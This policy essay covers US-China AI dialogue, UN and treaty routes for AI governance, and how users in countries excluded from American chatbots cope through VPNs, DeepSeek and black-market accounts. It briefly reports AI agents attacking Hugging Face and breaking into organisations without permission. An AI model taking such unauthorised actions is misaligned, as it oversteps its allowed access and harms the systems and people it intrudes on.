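The United States and China haven't agreed to freeze AI development. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, they agreed only to hold regular talks about AI and to set up a way to tell each other about serious incidents. The agreement doesn't settle who may buy chips or use models.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

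The American text is the White House's fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes its main commitments: a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" that would next meet by November, and a communication channel for incidents. Mint reported that China's foreign ministry announced both as part of an eight-point consensus.

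The US and Chinese governments differ over what to call the technology. The White House said both had agreed on "super intelligence", while the Chinese ministry said only that it respected the American wording and that all parties could discuss the name further. The difference hardly matters in a dialogue but would matter a lot in a treaty banning superintelligence.

Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites or other systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also speaking to VOA, expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic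 harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would produce many more alerts than Chan's, since agents have already broken into several organisations this year.

Triolo says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. This could be difficult, because a company may not know right away that its agents caused one. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, but it didn't find out that they were probably responsible until 20 July. If the agents had attacked a Chinese hospital, American officials would have had nothing to report for a week, and Beijing might have suspected a deliberate attack. The channel could still have helped, because Chinese officials could have used it to ask about the attack.

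Journalists have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. A closer precedent is a 1971 agreement that required the two governments to notify each other immediately of a specific event, any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. A hotline also works only if both sides answer it, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

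A US-China AI hotline is still worth having. Lee, a law professor in Seoul, argues in *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?* (2026) that global rules could take years to agree, and that emergency arrangements may be the most governments can accept in the meantime.

### What happened in Shenzhen

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, before the deadline, and talked about AI. It is less clear whether officials held a working session of the new dialogue or exchanged any testing methods.

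Xi called on China and the United States to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start unless a human is involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

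VOA found that the military agreement doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks. In November 2024, by contrast, Biden and Xi put into writing that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers more kinds of military action, but nobody has defined a "major" operation. Approving a machine's recommendation after two seconds would also count as human involvement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council similarly warned that commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

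Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He gave no details of what they would be or when the two governments would negotiate them, according to an NPR report, KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Sinocism's *APEC meeting; Xi-Putin-Trump trilateral; Xi-Trump meeting; Conference on Aging* (2026) summarises the four points of the declaration that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued in Shenzhen. They concern reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear weapons, and none is about AI.

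The United States became stricter about access that month. It tightened its chip rules three days before the meeting, over Chinese objections, and Bessent said the H200 would remain the best chip China could buy. Trump said he wanted China to have only older chips and would accept selling it none. Cui Fan, a trade economist in Beijing, concluded that Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). His conclusion seems accurate, and it means China would accept joint rules without getting the chips.

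Other countries had more reason to worry about Trump's announcement of penalties for American companies that build data centres abroad. "We're not going to allow that to happen," he said. The November chip rule had made these companies the easiest way for Malaysia or Brazil to get advanced chips, because American companies don't need the new country licence. If Trump follows through, such countries would lose that route, and their own companies would still need American permission.

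### The United Nations in September

The United Nations General Assembly opened its annual debate the week Xi visited Washington. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) describes that week's events on AI. Aguirre leads the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence.

On Monday 21 September, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards on AI were "unravelling", and cited the attack on Hugging Face. The same day, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that humans must keep control of AI. On Tuesday the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing" of AI in his farewell address. Presidents Macron of France and Stubb of Finland asked for stronger controls, while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern the technology.

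Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face spoke to the Security Council on Wednesday. They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Although common standards wouldn't stop a company from training a larger model, they would especially help countries that buy AI but can't test it, because their officials could rely on results from elsewhere.

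Most of these proposals fall well short of a development ban. Guterres's "pacing" would allow development to continue, and a promise of human control would still let companies build any system they believe they can control. Aguirre welcomed the speeches but wanted governments to go much further, with licences required before development and release, criminal liability for executives, and a halt to work on AI that improves itself. He also wanted each country to bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market.

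The American government opposes even a gradual move towards common rules. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, wrote after the summit with Xi that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reports. The United States has also asked the G20, the group of large economies, not to govern AI.

Aguirre also mentions capacity-building among the week's requests. In UN documents this usually means help with training, equipment and institutions. Guterres returned to the subject at a Security Council debate in November, saying that developing countries had little influence over technologies that would shape their economies. Yeni Şafak's *UN chief warns AI is transforming warfare, urges action on autonomous weapons* quotes his warning that an "AI divide" could cause other divisions.

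Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* says that governments in poorer countries also see different dangers than the few governments that lead in AI do. *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026), an opinion piece in the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian, says that African countries mostly use frontier models made elsewhere but may suffer more than their share of the resulting fraud, cyberattacks and job losses. Such countries have good reason to want both access to these models and restraints on them.

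### Access, restraint or both

India made access to AI the main theme of the international AI summit it hosted in New Delhi in February 2026. Dozens of countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that all humanity should share the benefits of AI. The declaration also took note of a charter on making basic AI resources affordable and widely available. The charter is voluntary, so it gives nobody a right to chips or models. Four months after endorsing the declaration, the United States barred Indians and all other foreigners from Fable 5.

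The Indian government's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 include the principle "innovation over restraint", which favours responsible innovation over caution when other things are equal. The government could sign a ban on superintelligence and still follow that principle, but it would find a cap on ordinary frontier training much harder to accept.

China builds frontier AI but can't freely buy the best chips. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 proposes helping poorer countries with computing power, data centres and training, and supports open-source AI and making the UN the main forum for rules. It also calls on governments to assess risks and share information about threats, but sets no limit on training AI models. When Premier Li Qiang presented the plan, he warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

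Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. According to Völkerrechtsblog, an international-law blog, this made China the first major power to formally propose an international institution for AI. The proposal suits China, since its companies publish many of the open-weight models that poorer countries would use. It also offers those countries something they want that the United States has not promised. A member would still need to know whether it could keep receiving new models if it had a dispute with Beijing.

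African governments have concentrated on building their own capacity. The African Union's Continental AI Strategy of 2024 calls for investment in skills, data and infrastructure, and for protection against harm. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African countries proposed a $60 billion AI fund for the continent of 1.5 billion people. The fund would be about two-thirds of what the Brazilian company Scala expects to spend on a single data-centre complex.

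Many of the same governments want to prohibit autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human control. West African states meeting in Freetown in April 2024 called for a binding treaty on them. Brazil, too, wants both a share in AI's benefits and a ban on these weapons. In December 2024 its Senate passed an AI bill that would forbid them. In July 2025 it hosted a meeting of BRICS leaders, who declared that every country has a right to benefit from AI and to make its own rules for it.

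A country may also need skilled people before it can benefit much from restraint or access. In *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, written before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July, Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026) argue that capacity-building should be the foundation of AI governance, because a country can't enforce rules without trained regulators, judges and auditors, or without tests in its own languages. A health ministry in Laos, for example, might have free access to a foreign model and still be unable to tell whether it gives safe advice in Lao.

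Bąk and his co-authors admit that policymakers in their region have hardly begun to discuss catastrophic risks, because they are struggling to keep up with the foreign AI they already use. This may be one reason the official documents from India, Africa and Brazil ask for so little restraint on frontier training, and another may be that a cap set today would prevent their own companies from catching up. An access restriction is much harder to reconcile with these documents, because access is what they request most often. A development ban could satisfy most of their requests if it came with a firm promise of access to the AI that remained legal. The nuclear bargain was similar, although these countries would have reason to ask for better terms this time.

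### The legal routes and who would vote

International lawyers have begun to discuss how governments could turn such requests into obligations. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) argues that technology companies' warnings require urgent legal efforts to regulate AI internationally. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, November 2026) argues that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways outsiders can verify and audit. If this is right, the main obstacle to a treaty is political.

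There are several legal routes, and a country's influence depends heavily on which one governments choose:

| Route | Who decides | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|
| US–China agreement | The two governments | The two governments |
| Treaty through the UN General Assembly | Up to 193 countries, with one vote each | Countries that ratify it |
| Security Council resolution | 15 members, five of them with a veto | All UN members |
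| New AI agency | Its members, under voting rules in its charter | Its members |
| Matching national laws | Each country's legislature | Companies that do business there |

The UN General Assembly gives Kenya the same vote as the United States, but a majority there can't bind a country that refuses to join a treaty. In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed country has joined it. A superintelligence treaty adopted in the same way might bind every country except those able to build superintelligence. The United States would also need a two-thirds Senate vote to approve a formal treaty, which is hard to get even when the president wants the treaty.

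The UN Security Council can bind every UN member at once, as it did in 2004 when it ordered all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists. Such a decision needs nine votes and no veto from the five permanent members, which are the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France. Africa has three of the ten temporary seats and no permanent one. The Council could therefore impose a ban on developing frontier AI on nearly every African country without their consent, but only if the permanent members accepted the same ban or exempted themselves.

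India and Brazil have long wanted permanent seats on the UN Security Council. Parsi explains in *There is No New World Order Without a Reformed UNSC* that the present veto holders block them, as does a rival group of countries that wants only more elected seats. He cites an AI simulation of 50 years of diplomacy in which admitting India, Brazil, Germany and Japan as permanent members raises the use of vetoes by more than 60%. Such a simulation is weak evidence, but more vetoes would clearly make agreement harder. India and Brazil may therefore have to choose between having more power over a future AI resolution and making one more likely to pass.

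Some treaty talks require consensus, which lets any participant block them. Governments began discussing autonomous weapons at the UN in 2013, and in December 2024, 166 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution on them. In late 2026, efforts to negotiate a binding treaty had another setback, according to Goldberg. If 13 years of talks haven't produced a treaty on weapons that so many governments dislike, a quick treaty on superintelligence seems unlikely without a serious shock.

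A new agency could divide power more flexibly. The International Atomic Energy Agency gives some board seats to the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and its full membership elects the rest. China's proposed organisation could copy this or give every member an equal vote. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes relying on national AI safety institutes instead. Its treaty would require strict oversight above a set amount of training compute, and an international network of institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. When governments formed such a network in 2024, Kenya was the only African member, and China, India and Brazil were not members. Under this plan, those three countries would have no say until they joined.

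Lawyers can also argue from existing law. The Oxford Process, a group that includes Harold Koh, has published statements on how international law applies to cyberattacks, each signed by more than 100 specialists. Koh said the work began because official talks were "all stalemated", according to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*, and the group plans to take up AI. Governments don't vote on these statements and don't have to obey them, but the statements may help a country that wants to complain. The International Court of Justice held in 1949 that a state may not knowingly let others use its territory to harm another state. That rule could apply to a government that ignored repeated attacks by a company's AI agents, but it would be hard to argue that it bans training.

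Agreements to report incidents are probably the quickest to arrange. An article in the online journal Just Security says governments could have them working within months without creating a new treaty body. The response to the Chernobyl accident in 1986 is a good precedent. Five months after the accident, governments adopted a convention that requires countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours. They didn't adopt a convention on the safety of nuclear power stations until 1994, and it contains no penalties.

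Countries with large markets could regulate frontier AI without waiting for the United States or China. In a plan summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the European Union's members jointly require tests and independent audits before a company may sell frontier AI to them. These countries have enough customers that a company would be reluctant to lose them. But if it refused the terms, people in those countries would lose access to its model, at least for a time. A poor country acting alone would have little influence. The plan would work better if its members also agreed to share their test results with countries that can't afford to run tests themselves.

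None of this shows that a treaty is always the best tool. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026) starts from the question of whether governments should use international law for AI at all. The answer probably depends on the problem. National law can deal with a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but it can't stop a company in another country from building a dangerous superintelligence.

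### Could Washington and Beijing agree to more?

Chris McGuire, a former American official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most that the United States and China can agree on. VOA reported that he told a panel the United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. On this view, neither government wants to stop, because each still hopes to come out ahead.

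The outcome of the November meeting mostly supports McGuire's view. It produced an unwritten understanding about military decisions and a promise of guardrails, but no limits on companies. Trump's position has moved a little, though. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. His announcement came as growing technology outages in the United States had led him to replace his cyber director.

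Close rivals can sometimes reach an agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons in 1972, once the Soviet arsenal had roughly caught up and neither side could expect to win by building more. But they could count each other's missile silos from satellites, which isn't possible with algorithms. A government that expects the first superintelligence to be decisive also has a stronger reason to cheat than either side had then.

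Chatham House argues that enforceable agreements are politically untenable for the United States and China at present, because the United States prefers to shield its industry from regulation and China can't accept outside access to confidential model weights and training methods. China's objection would rule out parts of MIRI's draft treaty, which has foreign inspectors review a developer's code and data. The objection applies less to counting chips or measuring a data centre's electricity use, so an agreement might begin with those forms of verification.

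The American objection depends more on who is president and how frightened he is of AI. Trump could drop the objection faster than the United States or China could build a system of inspections, but he could also return to it. That would worry Chinese leaders who remember that he withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018.

Most of the experts VOA interviewed had modest hopes for the near future. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the easiest step was for each government to explain how it sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Melanie Sisson of Brookings said even a small agreement could be a foundation for later ones. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Countries without frontier AI may get a better hearing at the next international AI summit, in Geneva in June 2027. LaForge and Orr want the middle powers to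 agree on red lines among themselves before they arrive.

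## How people fare in countries already cut off from leading AI

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't offer their chatbots in some countries, including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. People there have lived with these restrictions for years and have had to find substitutes or ways around them. Their experience is the closest thing to a test of long-term exclusion, but an imperfect one, because the careful studies date from 2023 and nobody seems to have measured how the blocks affect wages, schooling or health.

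### Country lists, phone numbers and passports

Each company publishes a list of the countries it serves and refuses accounts from the rest. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, Anthropic's list leaves out mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, Cuba, North Korea, Venezuela and some African countries. A company that sold subscriptions in Iran, Cuba or North Korea would risk prosecution under broad American sanctions, but no such embargo covers Hong Kong, and leaving it out is largely the companies' own decision.

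Early ChatGPT users needed an internet address and a phone number in a permitted country to open an account (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024, *Where there's a will there's a way*). In July 2024 OpenAI also began blocking requests that software in China sent directly to its models. The Chinese government restricts access too, and in 2023 officials told the country's technology companies not to offer ChatGPT. If OpenAI opened its service to China, a student in Shanghai probably still couldn't use it.

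Payment is another obstacle, because Visa and Mastercard cards issued in Russia have not worked with foreign companies since 2022. But a determined user can borrow a foreign card, buy a foreign phone number and connect through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes the traffic appear to come from another country.

Anthropic has made it harder for users to get around its country restrictions. In April 2026 it began requiring some users to photograph their passport and take a selfie, so a rented phone number is no longer enough. Several hundred Russian users lost their accounts in May, Inc. Russia reports, and a much larger wave of account losses followed in Russia and Hong Kong from 1 October. Some of the users who lost accounts had paid $200 a month and connected from the same foreign IP address for over a year.

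Anthropic had already extended its block to businesses abroad. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) announced a ban on any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places Anthropic doesn't serve. A Singapore firm owned by a company in Shenzhen therefore can't use Claude, even if all its programmers are Singaporean. Anthropic argues that Chinese law can force such firms to share data or help intelligence services wherever they operate. That worry is reasonable for a large technology group, but the rule has no minimum size, unlike the American chip rule of November 2026, so it bars a five-person design studio with a Chinese parent just as it bars Alibaba.

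Anthropic's policy on access to Claude, in force since 12 November 2026, depends on where users are and who owns their company, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access*. Neither test involves citizenship. Yet in late October people complained that they had lost their accounts after proving their identity with Russian documents, Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026) reports. One of them lives in New Zealand, which Anthropic serves. He wrote on Reddit that the company had charged him for another month two days earlier, according to The Insider's *Пользователи чат-бота Claude сообщили о блокировках своих аккаунтов*. Russians in Armenia described similar experiences.

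Anthropic says the checks are for security and compliance, and it has not confirmed that nationality caused any of these suspensions, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026). Some Chinese passport holders lost access after the same check while others kept it, which suggests that nationality alone doesn't determine who is suspended. If nationality does play a part, emigrants are losing access because of a government they may have left the country to avoid.

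### Scientists who used ChatGPT anyway

Bao and colleagues wanted to know whether OpenAI's block kept scientists from using ChatGPT. They couldn't see who had an account, so they looked for signs of ChatGPT in scientists' writing. Early versions of the chatbot overused words such as "delve" and "intricate". The researchers took thousands of abstracts that predated ChatGPT, had the chatbot polish them, and trained a classifier to tell the original and polished versions apart. They ran the classifier on papers scientists had posted online before publication.

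By August 2023 the classifier flagged about 22% of papers from China and 11% of those from countries where ChatGPT was allowed. The classifier makes mistakes, but it flagged only 2% to 4.5% of papers from before ChatGPT's release, at similar rates in both groups of countries. Chinese substitutes can't explain much of the difference either, because the first major one, Baidu's Ernie Bot, opened to the general public only at the end of that month.

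| Papers | First ten weeks after release | Whole period to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and medicine | No difference | 7.9 points higher where forbidden |
| Computing, physics, mathematics and others | 2.1 points lower where forbidden (could be chance) | 2.2 points higher where forbidden |

Scientists in China usually write in a second language, so they had more reason than most to want ChatGPT's help, and they might have used it even more without the block. To reduce the effect of language differences, Bao and colleagues compared only Asian countries where English isn't an official language, and use was still 2.2 points higher in the ones that OpenAI didn't serve. But China and Japan differ in many other ways, and over 80% of the papers from unserved countries were Chinese, so the result is very weak evidence about Iran or Cuba.

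The study shows that the block failed to stop a group with good technical skills and a strong motive. Within months, a market had grown up selling approved accounts, foreign phone numbers and access through intermediary servers. It is unclear whether a nurse or a shopkeeper could have found and afforded these, and the authors acknowledge that scientists may be unusually good at getting around the block.

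Researchers who bypassed the block gained only a little. Papers with signs of ChatGPT use ranked about two percentiles higher in views and downloads, but no higher in citations. So biologists who obeyed the rules in 2023 would mainly have gone without help polishing their English.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and it lifted the ban late that month after OpenAI responded. Because the ban came suddenly and applied to one country, economists could treat it as an experiment. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared Italians with Austrians, French and Spaniards over four working days before the ban and four after it:

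effect = (change in Italy) − (change in the other three countries)

Italians as a whole produced about as much as before. On an average day 23% of users did some productive work on the site, and the ban had no clear effect on that share. They closed fewer "issues", which are reports of bugs and unfinished tasks. The chance that a user closed one on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage points, about a third of the usual rate.

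Surprisingly, less experienced programmers did better without ChatGPT. They became about two percentage points more likely to produce something on a given day, and project owners accepted more of the changes they suggested. Kreitmeir and Raschky attribute this to the chatbot often giving wrong code that beginners couldn't recognise. They cite a test in which 52% of its answers to 517 programming questions were incorrect. They also acknowledge that ChatGPT may simply have been a distraction.

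We can't learn much from this about a long exclusion. The measurement covered four days, other AI coding tools still worked, and Italians' searches for VPNs jumped immediately. Both studies are also out of date, because they concern models that could polish a paragraph or suggest a few lines of code. Programmers today hand whole tasks to AI agents. The number of proposed code changes on GitHub linked to such agents rose from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). A beginner cut off today would probably lose much more than an Italian did in 2023, though she might still learn more without AI.

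No comparable study of the models of 2025 or 2026 seems to exist. It would be hard to base one on the 18-day shutdown of Fable 5, which cut off every customer at once and left nobody to compare them with. The October account closures might be more useful, because many programmers in Russia and Hong Kong lost Claude within a few days. Someone could compare their public output before and after the closures with that of programmers in Kazakhstan or Taiwan.

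### DeepSeek as the substitute

People who can't get American models often use Chinese ones. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights and runs a free chatbot, and Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates its market share in four countries that the American companies don't serve. These shares look enormous, but most people there don't use AI at all. Multiplying the two figures gives a rough idea of how many people DeepSeek reaches, if its share of the market is close to its share of users:

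| Country | Working-age people using any generative AI, late 2025 | DeepSeek's market share | People using DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 16.3% | 89% | 14.5% |
| Belarus | 8.4% | 56% | 4.7% |
| Russia | 8.0% | 43% | 3.4% |
| Cuba | 6.1% | 49% | 3.0% |

So DeepSeek is the main replacement for those who use AI, but it has brought the technology to only about one Cuban in 33.

DeepSeek also does well in countries where American services are legal. Microsoft estimates that people in Africa use it two to four times as much as people in other regions, and Euronews (2026) names Ethiopia, Zimbabwe and Uganda among its stronger markets. Price is probably the main reason, since users need neither a subscription nor a credit card. Chinese companies also promote it through African telecom firms. In many places it is the default chatbot on phones from Huawei and other Chinese makers, according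 to ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026).

These numbers are open to some doubt. Microsoft derives its estimates from data that its own products send back, then adjusts for the devices and internet access in each country. A Russian who reaches ChatGPT through a VPN may be hard to count, which would make DeepSeek's share look too high. Microsoft also competes with Chinese AI companies and gains if Washington worries about them. In *Microsoft warns that China is winning AI race outside the west*, Bright Simons of IMANI, a think tank in Ghana, said there was no "scientifically rigorous way" to tell whether DeepSeek was ahead in Africa. But he agreed that price matters, saying that Africans can't afford expensive systems and so turn to Chinese models, Meta's Llama or small African ones such as InkubaLM.

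People who can't use Claude or ChatGPT can turn to open-weight models such as DeepSeek. In general ability, the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months. That gap hardly matters for writing a letter to a landlord, but it matters a good deal to a programmer who competes with foreigners for contracts, or to a hospital looking for security weaknesses in its computers.

How well a model handles their language may matter more to most people. On South Korea's university entrance exam, taken in Korean, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. Microsoft credits this improvement with part of the recent surge in AI use in South Korea. A country that can't get the best model for its language could miss a similar improvement. It is unclear whether this is happening in Iran or Belarus. The multilingual test that Microsoft uses to track progress covers 14 languages,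 including Swahili and Yoruba, but neither Persian nor Russian.

An Iranian university with its own chips can run DeepSeek's published weights without sending anything to China, but most people use the app, which sends their questions to a Chinese company. Anthropic argues that Chinese law can compel such companies to hand over data. The United States, Germany and Australia have tried to limit the app over alleged security risks, and Microsoft forbids its staff to use it. The app also avoids subjects that the Chinese government censors, such as the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Anthropic keeps Claude out of Belarus and Cuba for security reasons, which leaves people there with an option that Anthropic itself would consider less safe.

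The absence of ChatGPT in China has also spurred the growth of models from Alibaba, Baidu and others, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). This has helped Chinese users, who now have several competitive chatbots in their own language. Cuba and Belarus have no company that could build such chatbots. So exclusion seems to harm people least in China, the country the United States most wants to hold back.

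### Shut out by a rule or by poverty

If the blocks made a large difference, people in the countries on the wrong side of them should use AI much less than their neighbours do. Microsoft's figures for the first quarter of 2026 seem to show this, or the opposite, depending on the neighbour:

| Country not served | Working-age people using AI | A neighbour with more | A neighbour with about the same |
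|---|---|---|---|
| China | 16.4% | Vietnam, 26.5% | India, 17.6% |
| Iran | 12.6% | Turkey, 17.4% | Iraq, 12.5% |
| Russia | 9.5% | Kazakhstan, 15.9% | Ukraine, 9.4% |
| Belarus | 9.6% | Poland, 31.0% | Ukraine, 9.4% |
| Cuba | 6.7% | Dominican Republic, 24.8% | Haiti, 8.5% |

Nobody can say how much of Russia's low figure is due to the block, because use varies so much among countries that have access. Armenians can use every major American chatbot, yet only 7.4% of them use any. Kazakhstan is probably the fairest comparison for Russia, because incomes are similar and many Kazakhs speak Russian, but the 6.4-point difference between the two countries is at best a rough estimate of the block's effect.

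AI use is also growing quickly in the blocked countries. Since the first half of 2025, it has risen by 31% in Iran, 28% in Belarus and 25% in Russia, compared with 18% worldwide.

Hong Kong would be a better test than any of these. It is rich and has good internet, and the main obstacle is that AI companies leave it off their lists of places they serve. Microsoft reports that 63.4% of working-age people use AI in Singapore, which resembles Hong Kong in many ways, but it publishes no figure for Hong Kong itself.

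The figures for China are doubtful too. China's official internet research centre counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or more than a third of the population, while Microsoft estimated 15.4% for that half-year. Microsoft also seems to use regional averages for many poorer countries. Twelve West African countries, including Nigeria and Mauritania, share the same figure in every period, and Venezuela has the same figure as Guyana and Suriname.

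Poverty clearly keeps many people from using AI, whatever the exact numbers. In the second quarter of 2026, 28.8% of working-age people in the Global North (the rich, industrialised countries) used AI, compared with 16.2% in the Global South, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's AI adoption rate over 40%, ranks 12th place globally* (2026). That gap of 12.6 percentage points was up from 9.8 in early 2025.

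Much of this gap comes from internet access. About 90% of people in the North are online and about 66% in the South. Dividing the first-quarter figures for AI use by these gives the rate among people who have the internet:

North: 27.5 ÷ 90.1 ≈ 31%

South: 15.4 ÷ 65.7 ≈ 23%

People in the Global North are about 1.8 times as likely to use AI as people in the Global South, but only about 1.3 times as likely among those already online. The second ratio is approximate because the internet figures cover the whole population and the AI figures cover only people aged 15 to 64. Weaker digital skills, cost and language presumably explain most of the remaining gap.

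About 2.2 billion people in the Global South have no internet. The countries Anthropic excludes have about 1.7 billion people, but 1.4 billion of them are in China and have good substitutes. Outside China, being offline keeps several times as many people from frontier AI as company rules do. Some people face both barriers. In Cuba, power cuts are frequent, and a $20 monthly subscription costs about as much as many people earn in a month from a state job. If OpenAI opened its service there, only people with a phone and a connection would gain a free chatbot.

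AI use is also uneven within poor countries. Nigeria's formal businesses use AI at levels comparable to those in the United States, according to a World Bank report described in Nairametrics' *Microsoft warns Africa risks becoming AI consumer, cites weak adoption* (2026). Microsoft estimates that about 10% of working-age Nigerians use AI. These findings could both be right, because most Nigerians work outside the formal economy. A survey by Google and the polling firm Ipsos found that well over 62% of Nigerians used AI, but it probably reached mostly people who were already online.

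### Where the computing power is

AI computing power is spread far more unequally than AI use. Dividing the shares in Epoch's 2025 survey of AI clusters by population gives the United States about 20 times as much computing power per person as China and about 140 times as much per person as the rest of the world. Surveys like this miss many clusters, especially secret ones, but no plausible correction would make the shares close to equal.

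People don't need chips nearby to use AI. The United States has most of the world's AI computing power but ranks 21st in AI use, with 31.3% of working-age people using it. The United Arab Emirates ranks first, with 70.1%. But the location of the chips determines who can turn the service off. China has enough chips of its own to keep serving its people whatever the US government does. Cuba depends entirely on foreign companies, as do nearly all the African countries that nobody has blocked.

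### Who gets round the blocks

The most capable users in excluded countries seem to have got the most access. In September 2026 Anthropic accused seven Chinese AI developers of training their models on Claude's answers. According to Anthropic's figures, reported by Inc. Russia, Alibaba had more than 151 million exchanges with Claude, and DeepSeek had over 12 million in two weeks. Beijing called the accusations groundless, and outsiders can't check them. If they are even roughly right, a block meant largely to keep Claude from such companies failed to do so, but still kept out people who wouldn't break the rules.

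Russia is similar on a smaller scale. A manager at Yandex and a product director at Sber, a state-controlled bank, were among those who lost accounts in October. Staff at both companies had been using Claude even though their employers build their own AI models, and they can fall back on those models if they lose it. But a small firm that relied on Claude Code to maintain its software may have to change tools in the middle of a job.

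*Claude封号简史*, an article on the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体, reports that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, 5% to 7% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to have broken its terms. Total revenue was about $33 billion, so these customers brought in between $1.65 billion and $2.3 billion. The site assumes that much of this came from Chinese users. That is plausible, but the total would also include people in permitted countries who broke other rules.

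Anthropic would presumably prefer to stop Alibaba and leave students alone. The trouble is that they can look alike. It says Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, sent over 23 million requests through 5,400 fake accounts between May and July:

23,000,000 ÷ 5,400 ÷ 92 days ≈ 46 requests per account per day

A busy programmer can easily send 46 requests a day, so the company can't pick out a laboratory's accounts by volume alone and also looks at location, payment and passports. Losing an account does more harm to an honest user in Hong Kong, who usually has only one, than to a laboratory with thousands.

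Students, patients and dissidents probably lose the most, but there is almost no direct evidence about them. Nobody seems to have counted how many students in Tehran or Havana pay for black-market accounts, or asked what students without accounts are missing. Dissidents are even harder to study. An activist in Minsk who wants help translating reports of arrests can use a Russian chatbot, a Chinese one, or an American one through a VPN. The American one is probably the safest place for her questions, but she may have to send a copy of her passport to open an account, and the company may then close it because of where she lives.

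## What a development ban would cost people and what it would spare them

A development ban would leave no one a substitute for the systems it forbids, whereas a Belarusian who can't open a Claude account can often use DeepSeek instead. Most proposed bans let existing models keep running, so people would mainly lose whatever stronger AI would have done for them. They might also wait longer for present models to become cheap enough for everyone. In return, everyone would face a smaller risk of catastrophe, whether or not they use AI.

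### What existing models have done in field trials

World Bank researchers tested an AI tutor in nine public secondary schools in Benin City, Nigeria, in June and July 2024 (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025, *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*). They offered students aged about 15 after-school English practice with Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4, and chose participants by lot from those who were interested. Vota (2025) reports that 800 students attended. Pairs of students shared a computer for up to twelve 90-minute sessions while a teacher kept them on task.

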